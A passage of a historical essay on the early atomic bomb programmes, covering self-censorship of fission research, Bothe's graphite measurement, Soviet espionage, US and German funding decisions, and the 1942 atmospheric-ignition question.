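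In 1939 a single laboratory could defeat the scheme by mailing a paper to *Nature*, so the most optimistic laboratory could decide for everyone else. Breit's 1940 plan removed that power, because a laboratory that wanted to publish had to get past an editor, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal.

The promise about credit was kept in at least one important case. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley made the first plutonium in the winter of 1940 to 1941 and, according to *Inference* (2021), submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. The journal printed the discovery paper in 1946, and Seaborg lost no credit because of the delay.

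### Did the graphite secret cost Germany a reactor?

The best-known claim for self-censorship is that withholding Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon hindered the German project. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and found far more absorption than Fermi had. The Germans gave up graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German physicists would have known that something was wrong with their own.

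Bothe put a neutron source inside a ball of graphite bricks and measured how the neutrons thinned out with distance. The faster they disappear, the more the graphite absorbs. The relation is

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²),

where σₐ is the absorption cross section, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ is the cross section for scattering (bouncing a neutron off without absorbing it), and L is the diffusion length, a measure of how far a slow neutron gets before a nucleus absorbs it. Bothe found L to be about 36 centimetres and took σₛ to be 4 barns, which gave 9.2 millibarns for his graphite. To find out how much of that came from impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for carbon itself. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a colleague in the German project, had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

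Most accounts treat this as a blunder. *Piles of piles* (2020) compares Bothe's diffusion length with a correct value of about 50 centimetres and mentions the suspicion that boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly, had contaminated his graphite. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, said in 1967 that air between the bricks had spoiled the experiment.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and simulated the experiment with modern data. They found that air could not be the explanation, because one per cent of it would have roughly doubled the absorption. Bothe's real error was the scattering value, which he took from Heisenberg and which came from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935. It was about a fifth too low, and because σₛ stands in the denominator,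 it made the absorption too high. With the modern value, his graphite comes out at 7.7 millibarns. It was still worse than anything Fermi tested:

| Graphite | Absorption, recalculated (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| DCC, probably the graphite in Fermi's 1940 test | 5.2 | 3.0 |
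| Speer, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the Chicago reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe's result was therefore correct for the graphite he could get, though not for carbon itself. His ash test had missed the boron because much of it leaves with the smoke when graphite burns, which nobody understood until the 1950s. Fermi ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. Even Fermi's 3.0 was partly luck, because the boron in his graphite should have raised the result, but his method underestimated absorption and lowered it. When the Met Lab, the project's laboratory in Chicago, repeated the measurement in 1942, it got 4.9.

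American graphite was also too impure at first. It improved after the discovery that a Pennsylvania refinery produced unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. A test pile made with this graphite reached a *k* of 0.995 in May 1942. The government then took over capacity at National Carbon, the largest manufacturer, which raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees to boil off other impurities. Park and colleagues estimate that finding the coke contributed about twice as much to the final purity as the purification did. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

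Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen also found the boron, without Fermi's help, when he measured about seven parts per million in the Siemens graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but still rejected carbon, arguing that nobody could make it purer in practice. If Bothe had known of Hanle's result and had averaged the Columbia scattering value with a higher one from Cambridge, as he did in 1944, he would have got 5.0 for carbon, almost exactly the figure the Americans were using.

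Specialist opinion on the German project has moved towards this view. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, still argued that the science did not require Germany to drop carbon and that doing so delayed the project by two years. They cited a 1947 letter in which Siemens told Heisenberg that purer graphite would have been no problem, and a 1980 analysis which found that a large enough graphite reactor could have run even on Bothe's figures. Park and colleagues think that Siemens was referring to heating, which does not remove boron, and that the larger reactor would have been impractical. In February 2026 Popp and de Klerk, now writing with Reed, accepted the correction in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, which calls Bothe's measurement absolutely correct and heavy water the right choice for Germany.

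They also suggest that cost mattered. The world's only large heavy-water plant was in Norway, which Germany occupied in the spring of 1940, and the Reich did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. However, they date the army's choice to May 1940 and also say that it rested on an experiment that Bothe and Jensen did eight months later. No document records the decision, as Popp and de Klerk had pointed out in 2023. If May is right, the January 1941 measurement can only have confirmed a choice the army had already made.

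Fermi's number might still have helped Germany if he had published it in the summer of 1940. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns from theory, and a measurement from Columbia that agreed with him would have immediately cast doubt on Bothe's result. The Germans might then have looked for cleaner carbon while the army was still interested. But they would have had to find it during a coke shortage, and even with a reactor they would have been a long way from a bomb. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of the latest book by the leading historian of the German project, Reed (2025) lists poor coordination, low priority and scarce resources among the causes of the project's failure, and considers the chance of a German bomb remote throughout.

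### Results that reached print anyway

Several results of the kind that Szilard wanted to hide did appear in journals. *Fission and Chain Decay of Uranium* (Zeldovich and Khariton, 1940) reviewed the whole subject in a Russian journal in August 1940. According to Ord, Soviet physicists also correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the *Physical Review* that year, but the countries that would have benefited apparently did not notice. The Germans might still have noticed a paper by Fermi, who was far better known to them.

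The Germans certainly read McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, had worked out in the summer of 1940 that a reactor would produce a new explosive, but he thought it would be element 93, neptunium, which decays too quickly to use. Popp and de Klerk report that the American journal reached Berlin by July or August, and that he learned from it that the explosive would be element 94, plutonium. The protesters of June 1940 were right on this point, because the letter had given Germany a real clue to plutonium.

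Germany did almost nothing with the clue. Making even a trace of plutonium for study required either a working reactor or a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and Germany had no suitable cyclotron until 1944. Turner's silence also deserves only limited credit, because von Weizsäcker had most of the same idea within about two months of Turner. British physicists worked out the theory in early 1941.

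### The Soviet Union

The withheld papers probably mattered more in the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists knew that graphite and heavy water were good moderators, but they considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator form a uniform mixture. In 1940 they correctly calculated that such a mixture would not work with natural uranium. In July 1939 Szilard had thought of spacing lumps of uranium through the graphite instead, and the paper he withheld in February 1940 dealt with reactors of uranium and carbon. Its publication could have shown Soviet physicists this arrangement. Until 1943 they went on believing that a reactor needed enriched uranium.

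It is hard to say how much this delayed them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Soviet government gave fission a much lower priority, and the revived programme of 1943 had only about 20 scientists. The missing idea therefore held back perhaps a year of active research, followed by nearly two years in which little would have happened anyway.

In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. That June, two of Igor Kurchatov's associates announced in the *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. The lack of an American response looked equally suspicious. Breit's committee could hide what papers contained, but not the fact that they had stopped appearing. Ord doubts that the United States could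 have avoided this.

Spies then gave the Soviet Union details of the secret research. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from intelligence that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. They turned to uneven arrangements of the reactor's materials and almost immediately found the right one. That spring an informant code-named Perseus delivered 237 summaries of secret American papers. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British programme, worked from August 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and later handed over a very detailed account of the bomb's mechanism. In 1944 Kurchatov, by then the head of the Soviet programme, said his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet source put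 the total after the war at 10,000.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved usually run from one to two years. Ord takes the two-year figure from the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on the argument that without spies, Soviet physicists would have learned about plutonium in August 1945 instead of March 1943. That assumes none of them would have thought of it in the meantime, although Turner, von Weizsäcker and the British each did. Uranium was also scarce in the Soviet Union. Kurchatov said that ore captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, and earlier knowledge saves less time when material is the bottleneck. Two years therefore looks like a high estimate.

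The spies got past the security of government projects, which began later than Breit's scheme and had a much harder task. Withholding a paper keeps a result from people who rely on journals for news, but it can't stop a colleague from carrying documents out of the laboratory.

### The Smyth Report

By 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, expected secrecy to weaken as thousands of scientists returned to universities and talked about their work. He commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write an official account for the public, and the government released it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report described isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium. It left out some technical details, including implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it with explosives. Groves intended the report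 to set a clear limit, so that scientists could discuss what was in it and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the omitted secrets.

The book would have greatly helped a country starting from nothing, because it showed which methods had worked. The Soviet Union already had most of the information and used the book largely to check its spies' reports, which were not always reliable. However, it learned something new when the censors removed a sentence on reactor poisoning from the second version. In reactor poisoning, a reactor produces xenon, which absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. This had stopped the first large American plutonium reactor in September 1944. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

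Many of the scientists thought Groves was protecting very little. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how project veterans argued that there was "no secret to be kept". It also describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out that autumn to learn and publish how the bomb worked, which displeased the War Department.

### The balance of delay and cost

The evidence supports a delay of at most a few months in Germany's search for pure graphite, and possibly none. There is a stronger case that the Soviets lost more time, perhaps a year of useful work on reactors, but it rests on what Soviet physicists failed to think of. No document shows that they would have read Szilard's paper and acted on it. By 1949 espionage had probably made up for that loss. Britain, though an ally, also went without Fermi's figure for graphite for a time. Its physicists,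 who included Halban and Kowarski after their escape from France, made their own measurement, which was too pessimistic, and preferred heavy water until the Americans told them of the error. This had little effect, since they had decided to put their limited manpower into uranium-235.

The British episode shows how outside checking could help. Bothe had made a similar measurement, but no foreign colleague could compare results with him. American secrecy was only part of his problem. In early 1940 the German army ordered members of its project to keep results secret from one another, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle, in Göttingen, had found the boron. Hanle's report would have helped him more than a paper from New York.

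Isolation also wasted effort. Weart's later study, *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, traces the history of the four-factor formula, a basic tool for designing reactors. For a reactor so large that no neutrons escape, the formula gives *k* = *ηεpf*. *η* is the number of neutrons released for each slow neutron that the uranium absorbs, *ε* accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons, *p* is the share of neutrons that slow down without being lost to uranium-238, and *f* is the share of slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs instead of the moderator. The formula lets a designer see which loss is worth reducing. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it independently at least six times, but most of the groups then ignored it, and only two combined it with experiments.

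Scientists would not have caught every mistake even if they had kept publishing openly. The faulty scattering value for carbon and a better one from Cambridge had both been in print since 1935, yet Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all started with the faulty one. Bothe switched to an average of the two in 1944, while the Manhattan Project kept using the faulty value.

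## How governments responded, and the race with Germany, 1939 to 1945

On 17 March 1939, in the same week that he met Szilard and Teller in Washington to argue about publication, Fermi told a group of US Navy officers that a chain reaction might provide power or make a bomb. Pegram had arranged the meeting by telephone. According to Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Navy expressed interest, asked to be kept informed, and did nothing else. But *Piles of piles* reports that it also contributed $1,500 to Columbia's research on graphite. The US government eventually spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb, but it did not commit itself to anything on that scale for another three and a half years.

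### Einstein's letter

Szilard and Wigner tried again in July. They visited Albert Einstein, who was on holiday at Peconic on Long Island, and told him about the chain reaction. Szilard recalled that Einstein understood the consequences at once. A few days later, Szilard decided to appeal to President Franklin Roosevelt and went back to Einstein with Teller to settle the wording of a letter, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007). Einstein signed two versions, according to *Black holes were born* (2023). The letter, dated 2 August 1939, told the President that atomic power and bombs might be possible, urged the government to secure supplies of uranium, and suggested that Germany might already be working on a bomb.

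Szilard and Teller wanted Einstein's signature because Roosevelt would recognise his name but not theirs. They had reason to be careful, since the French physicists had turned down a proposal that spring after seeing only two refugees' names on it. The letter still took ten weeks to reach the President. Alexander Sachs, a friend of Szilard's and an economist who advised Roosevelt, brought it to him on 11 October, nearly six weeks into the war in Europe. Roosevelt reportedly replied that Sachs wanted "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". He told an aide to set up an advisory committee with Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and this became the Uranium Committee.

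### Two years of small grants

The committee consisted of Briggs and two officers, one from the Army and one from the Navy, with scientists attending as guests. It met on 21 October and reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. The members mentioned both atomic power and a bomb as possibilities, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy then provided $6,000, but Smyth found no record of the transfer before February 1940. By November 1940 Columbia had spent about $3,200 of it on graphite and cadmium.

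Einstein wrote a second letter in March 1940 to prod the government. By the time the Uranium Committee met again in late April, experiments had confirmed that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and news had come from Berlin that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute was now set aside for uranium research. Those at the meeting generally felt that the work should go faster, but the committee made no recommendation because Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon was due soon. The result arrived within weeks and was encouraging. In June an advisory group asked for about $140,000. That same month Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to direct civilian research for the military, and placed the Uranium Committee under it. Columbia signed the first contract under the new arrangement, for $40,000, on 8 November 1940.

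By November 1941, two years after its first report, the committee had approved 16 projects worth a total of about $300,000. Smyth compares this with the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which by then had a budget of several million dollars. Radar was already useful in the war, while nobody in Washington knew whether a uranium bomb would need a few kilograms of material or many tons.

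### Why the estimates varied so much

Ord points out that the cost of a uranium bomb was the amount of uranium-235 it would need multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and both numbers were unknown. If each could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the bomb's cost could be a hundred times higher or lower.

The first number was hard to pin down because small errors in the physics grow quickly. A neutron crosses some average distance in uranium before it splits a nucleus, and the critical radius of a sphere is roughly proportional to that distance. The distance shrinks as the metal gets denser and as the cross section for fission gets larger. If ρ is the density and σ the cross section, the critical mass M therefore follows

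M ∝ ρ × (1 / ρσ)³ = 1 / (ρ²σ³).

In early 1940 nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure σ for fast neutrons properly, so anyone calculating the critical mass had to guess σ. A guess of three times the true value would make the calculated mass 27 times too small.

Francis Perrin, who worked with Joliot in Paris, published the first estimate of how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction in May 1939. He calculated 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons if a surrounding material reflected escaping neutrons back into it. Either figure would have made a bomb too heavy for an air force to use. Perrin seems to have been thinking of ordinary uranium, as almost everyone was that spring, although Ord describes the figures as being for uranium-235.

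In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235, assuming the fast neutrons that an explosion requires. Their answer was "not a matter of tons, but something like a pound or two". In March they set this out in a secret memorandum to the British government and proposed a five-kilogram bomb with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Popp and colleagues note that Frisch and Peierls seriously underestimated the critical mass but had the essential physics right, and that the work apparently took them only a few days.

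Frisch and Peierls also wrote in the memorandum that no shelter would protect large numbers of people if Germany had the weapon, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. They argued for building one solely as a deterrent, so they wanted Britain to start production quickly even if it never meant to use the bomb in an attack.

### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

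The British government set up the MAUD Committee under G. P. Thomson in 1940. Its final report of July 1941, written mostly by James Chadwick, concluded that a bomb was feasible with about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Britain started its own secret programme, Tube Alloys, soon afterwards. Nagamiya (2026) explains in *The Atomic Bomb* that German bombing and a shortage of money made large separation plants impractical in Britain, so British scientists increasingly needed American industry.

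In the United States, meanwhile, Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice in the spring of 1941. Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, led the review. His group's first report, in May, described slow-neutron bombs, which would not have worked. Popp and colleagues find this strange, because Americans had access to the MAUD discussions. Ernest Lawrence raised the idea of fast neutrons in the second report that July.

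In the usual account, which Ord follows, the British sent their report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in the late summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence what the British had found, and the two campaigned for a larger effort. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, also dates the start of the joint project to Oliphant's intervention. Szilard said after the war that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners", and that Oliphant should receive it first.

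Briggs deserves some of this blame, but he was not the only obstacle. In June 1941 he proposed spending $583,000 over six months, and Bush's committee approved $241,000, although Bush knew the British were concluding that a bomb was almost certainly feasible. Bush and his deputy James Conant informally saw a draft of the British report that summer. They kept it from Compton's reviewers because Bush wanted a separate check on its conclusions before he took them to the President. Oliphant helped by giving the result directly to American physicists, who understood it and could press Bush to act.

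Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs brought him Einstein's letter. The President told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be made and at what cost, and limited policy discussions to six people, excluding the scientists doing the work. Compton's third report, dated 6 November, predicted bombs within three or four years. Bush's organisation planned the expansion at a meeting on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Army did not join the project until the following summer. The project's first Army commander, Colonel James Marshall, moved too slowly for his superiors, who replaced him with Leslie Groves on 17 September 1942. The project received a high priority for scarce materials the same month.

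Uncertainty about the physics explains part of the American delay. In October 1939, it was reasonable to spend a few thousand dollars measuring how carbon absorbs neutrons before spending millions. The delay in 1940 is harder to excuse. That year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham removed much of the uncertainty with a calculation that any good theorist in the United States could have done. The Uranium Committee was waiting for measurements relevant to a reactor, and it commissioned no comparable study of a bomb.

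### The scale of the commitment

By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on fission in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three, more than a hundred times as much. Most of the $15 million came late in the first period, since the committee had approved only $300,000 by November 1941. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. Conditions were poor and many workers left, so close to half a million people worked on the project at some point.

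Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building and running factories. The uranium separation complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about 60 per cent of the money, and the plutonium reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, Washington, about 20 per cent. Los Alamos took 4 per cent. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to one per cent of the electricity generated in the country. When Bohr saw the project, he joked that he had been right in 1939 about the effort a bomb would take. But the project took about 0.4 per cent of national output at its peak, and its total cost equalled nine days of American war spending.

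Most of the early estimates below come from Ord, and *Piles of piles* gives those of Compton's third report:

| Quantity | Early estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Material for one bomb | Perrin, 1939: 13 to 44 tons; Frisch and Peierls, 1940: a pound or two; MAUD, 1941: 10 kg of uranium-235 | About 51 kg of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb, more than twice what the design needed |
| Energy released | MAUD: 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
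| Uranium-235 plant | MAUD: $20 million for ten bombs a year | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per uranium bomb | MAUD: $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Cost of the programme | Compton: $80 million to $130 million | $1.8 billion |
| Time to a usable bomb | Compton, November 1941: three to four years | Three years and nine months |

By 1941 the estimates of the bomb's size and power were good enough for planning, but the cost estimates were far too low. The British estimate for the plant was too low by a factor of more than 40. Compton's estimate left out plutonium production, so it is fairer to compare it with the $1.2 billion that Oak Ridge cost, which was 9 to 15 times his figure. These errors probably helped the project. Bush took Roosevelt a proposal for a weapon that was expected to cost about as much as a large military programme, and nobody had to decide in 1941 whether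 it was worth nearly $2 billion.

Compton predicted dates much better than costs. In December 1941 he promised a chain reaction by October 1942 and usable amounts of plutonium by the end of 1944. The Chicago reactor started two months late, and the first separated plutonium was on its way to Los Alamos around February 1945. The project stayed this close to its timetable because the government gave it more money whenever part of the work fell behind.

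### What Germany decided

In the autumn of 1939 Germany had a more serious programme than the United States. Civilian officials meeting in Berlin that April had already recommended a ban on uranium exports. The Army took over the research within days of war breaking out, convened the country's leading nuclear physicists on 16 September, and soon moved into the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. The institute's Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for America in January 1940. The news that worried the Uranium Committee in April 1940 was therefore accurate. From what was known in Washington that spring, Germany appeared to be ahead.

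Germany and the United States were roughly level in reactor experiments until the middle of 1942, when groups in Leipzig and Chicago each built an arrangement that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. But the Chicago experiment was much larger. Fermi's group used 32 tons of graphite, while the Leipzig group used 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 of heavy water. The German Army had already lost interest in late 1941, as its advance on Moscow stalled and the economy came under strain. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, who oversaw the Army's research, told the institutes that the uranium work had to be certain of producing an application "in the foreseeable future". The next day, at the planning meeting in Washington, Compton took charge of developing reactors for plutonium. On 16 December the German Army decided to cut the uranium project's funding severely and return it to a civilian research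 council.

Werner Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the munitions minister, in early June 1942. He told Speer that fission had military uses but that Germany could not produce a bomb, because it had no way of separating isotopes on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a reactor. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes the meeting as confirming the low priority the project already had, though historians often treat it as the moment of decision. Popp and colleagues put the project's entire wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

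Gottstein (2016) argues in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take many years, and that neither Germany nor, probably, its enemies could build one during the war. Gottstein worked for years at the institute Heisenberg directed after the war and writes in Heisenberg's defence, so his claim that Heisenberg was privately relieved deserves caution. The conclusion itself fits what the German government did.

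How hard the German physicists tried is still an open question. The historian Mark Walker thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply and argue that a German bomb programme never started, since nobody in Germany worked out how a fast-neutron bomb would function and no official asked for such a study. They also think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb at any point in the war. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun an aggressive, coordinated effort by about mid-1940 and almost everything had gone well.

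### What the Allies knew

The Allies were slow to learn any of this. The British and American programmes both began out of fear of a German bomb, yet Ord finds that neither country spied much on the German programme. He calls this surprising, especially since they put great effort into sabotaging the heavy-water plant in Norway. Preston (2017) describes a harder problem, in which analysts had to piece together fragments from many sources and assumed the worst where information was missing.

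At least one of those fragments pointed to the right conclusion. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) recounts how a Norwegian informant at the plant told the British that by the summer of 1942 its heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. This popular account treats the addresses as confirmation that the German work was exploratory, and presents Britain's failure to tell the Americans as regrettable. The evidence was weaker than that, because small deliveries to laboratories would also be expected at the start of a large reactor programme, and a uranium-235 bomb would have required no heavy water.

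Groves began a proper intelligence effort in 1943. It led to the Alsos mission, a joint unit of the Manhattan Project, Army intelligence, the Navy and Bush's research office. Its teams followed the advancing armies. They found that nobody in Italy had been working on nuclear explosives. On 25 August 1944 they entered Paris just behind the first French tanks and found Joliot waiting at his laboratory with the names of the leading German researchers. In late November they reached Strasbourg, where von Weizsäcker had left letters and files in his office. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led the mission's scientists, found in these papers the first good evidence that Germany had no bomb programme of any size. The mission kept looking until April 1945, when it found Heisenberg's last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a wine cellar at Haigerloch.

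Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war before Groves took command in September 1942. At that point the United States had spent less than one per cent of its eventual total on the bomb. The Allies learned of Germany's decision more than two years later, when Goudsmit read the papers in Strasbourg. Spending in 1944 alone made up about half of the total, so most of the money had been spent by then.

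### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos from Liverpool with Chadwick in 1944. He believed that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said that he was unhappy about the work but could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had long since abandoned their bomb project, he resigned and returned to England. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

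Rotblat had a second reason to doubt the project's purpose: he had heard an American general say that the real aim of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, The Independent reported. When he asked to leave, security officers showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying, as Rotblat recalled in a 1985 article quoted in Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). They let him go but forbade him to tell his colleagues why, so his departure could not prompt anyone else at Los Alamos to ask whether the original reason for the work still held.

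After Germany surrendered in May 1945, nobody needed secret intelligence to know that there was no German bomb to deter. The government still had a war with Japan to finish and a nearly completed weapon, so the project continued, and the Trinity test followed ten weeks after the surrender. Frisch and Peierls's argument had given the scientists a reason to start the work, but no reason to finish it against a different enemy who had no prospect of a bomb.

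### Was the race a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, who studies threats to humanity's survival at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that the Manhattan Project's scientists were racing against nobody. He argues that they pushed for the bomb and worked on it because they feared a German monopoly. Germany had decided against a major programme in 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. Without the scientists, he argues, the United States would not have made such an effort, and in peacetime it would have struggled to justify the cost. He concludes that their main achievement was to make nuclear weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade. He speculates that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the prospects for controlling it might have been much better.

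The figure of a decade is the weakest part of this argument. By July 1941 British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Soviet spies passed on a summary of their report that September. Three governments would still have known that the weapon was possible, and at least one of them would probably have pursued it before the mid-1950s. A delay of several years is easier to defend, since no other country was spending nearly as much as the United States.

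Ord, writing the same year, judged that racing was reasonable given what people knew. Germany had started early, and he thought it also had enough industry, because it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb. Popp and colleagues put the rocket at about two billion marks and the bomb at about two billion dollars, which means Germany spent less in absolute terms but about the same share of a smaller economy. Ord thinks Germany's main weakness was a shortage of exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out.

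He also concedes that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb more likely. But it reduced the chance that Hitler would be the only leader who had one. Someone who feared any use of nuclear weapons would have weighed those two effects differently from someone who feared a German monopoly above all, as most of the refugees did in 1940.

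Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given the information they had, so he and Ord disagree less about 1939 and 1940 than their conclusions suggest. Belfield has the stronger case for the years after 1942, when the United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to beat a rival it had barely investigated. Better intelligence might not have stopped the project. If the Americans had learned in late 1942 that Germany had shelved its bomb, they still wouldn't have known whether Speer might change his mind or how long the war would last. But the news would have given Roosevelt and the scientists a reason to reconsider before they had built the factories, and looking for that information would have cost very little compared with Oak Ridge.

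Einstein told *Newsweek* in March 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing." He could not have known this in August 1939. His letter produced a committee and $6,000, and Frisch and Peierls did far more to bring the bomb about. When people asked Frisch why he had not dropped the idea and kept quiet, he answered that the country was at war, that the idea was reasonably obvious, and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. The evidence that Popp and colleagues have assembled indicates that German scientists had not. The idea was also less obvious than Frisch thought, since Compton's reviewers in the United States were still describing a slow-neutron bomb more than a year after he and Peierls wrote their memorandum.

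## The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In July 1942, two months before the United States committed itself fully to the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer called a small group of theoretical physicists, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber, to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb would work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the tradition that they settled the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires enormous heat. Enrico Fermi had suggested to Teller in 1941 that a fission bomb could supply that heat and ignite deuterium, the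 heavy isotope of hydrogen.

At Berkeley, Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe described this in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei could fuse, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release a lot of energy. If that energy heated the nearby air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The group also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans.

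Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior and the head of the Met Lab. He took the train to Chicago, where Compton met him and drove him to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Compton wrote in his memoir that they agreed that further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen. He later said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

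Bethe, meanwhile, concluded that two nitrogen nuclei were incredibly unlikely to get close enough to fuse. Each has seven protons, so they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. He recalled that this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as Oppenheimer got back. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, adding that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Ord describes the same assumptions as very conservative. Both may be right, since a first estimate of a danger should err towards overestimating it.

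The Berkeley group was much too optimistic about the hydrogen bomb. It reported that one method could be "guaranteed to work", but the first such bomb took another ten years. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but later found it very difficult. This mistake made the threat to the atmosphere look larger than it was. A fission bomb was very unlikely to ignite nitrogen in the open air, since physicists had trouble igniting even a vessel of pure deuterium on purpose.

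A related question came up in Germany, probably at Heisenberg's meeting with Albert Speer that June. Speer wrote after the war that he had asked Heisenberg whether physicists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. In the passage that Ord quotes, Speer says that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth might become a glowing star, but sometimes joked that scientists might set the globe on fire one day. Speer was asking about runaway fission, which is less plausible than runaway fusion because ordinary air, water and rock contain almost nothing that can sustain it. Speer says that Hitler saw little benefit in the subject, and the German Army had decided to cut the project's funding six months before the June meeting, though some retellings claim that Hitler did without a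 bomb because he feared a runaway reaction.

### What the physicists had worked out before Trinity

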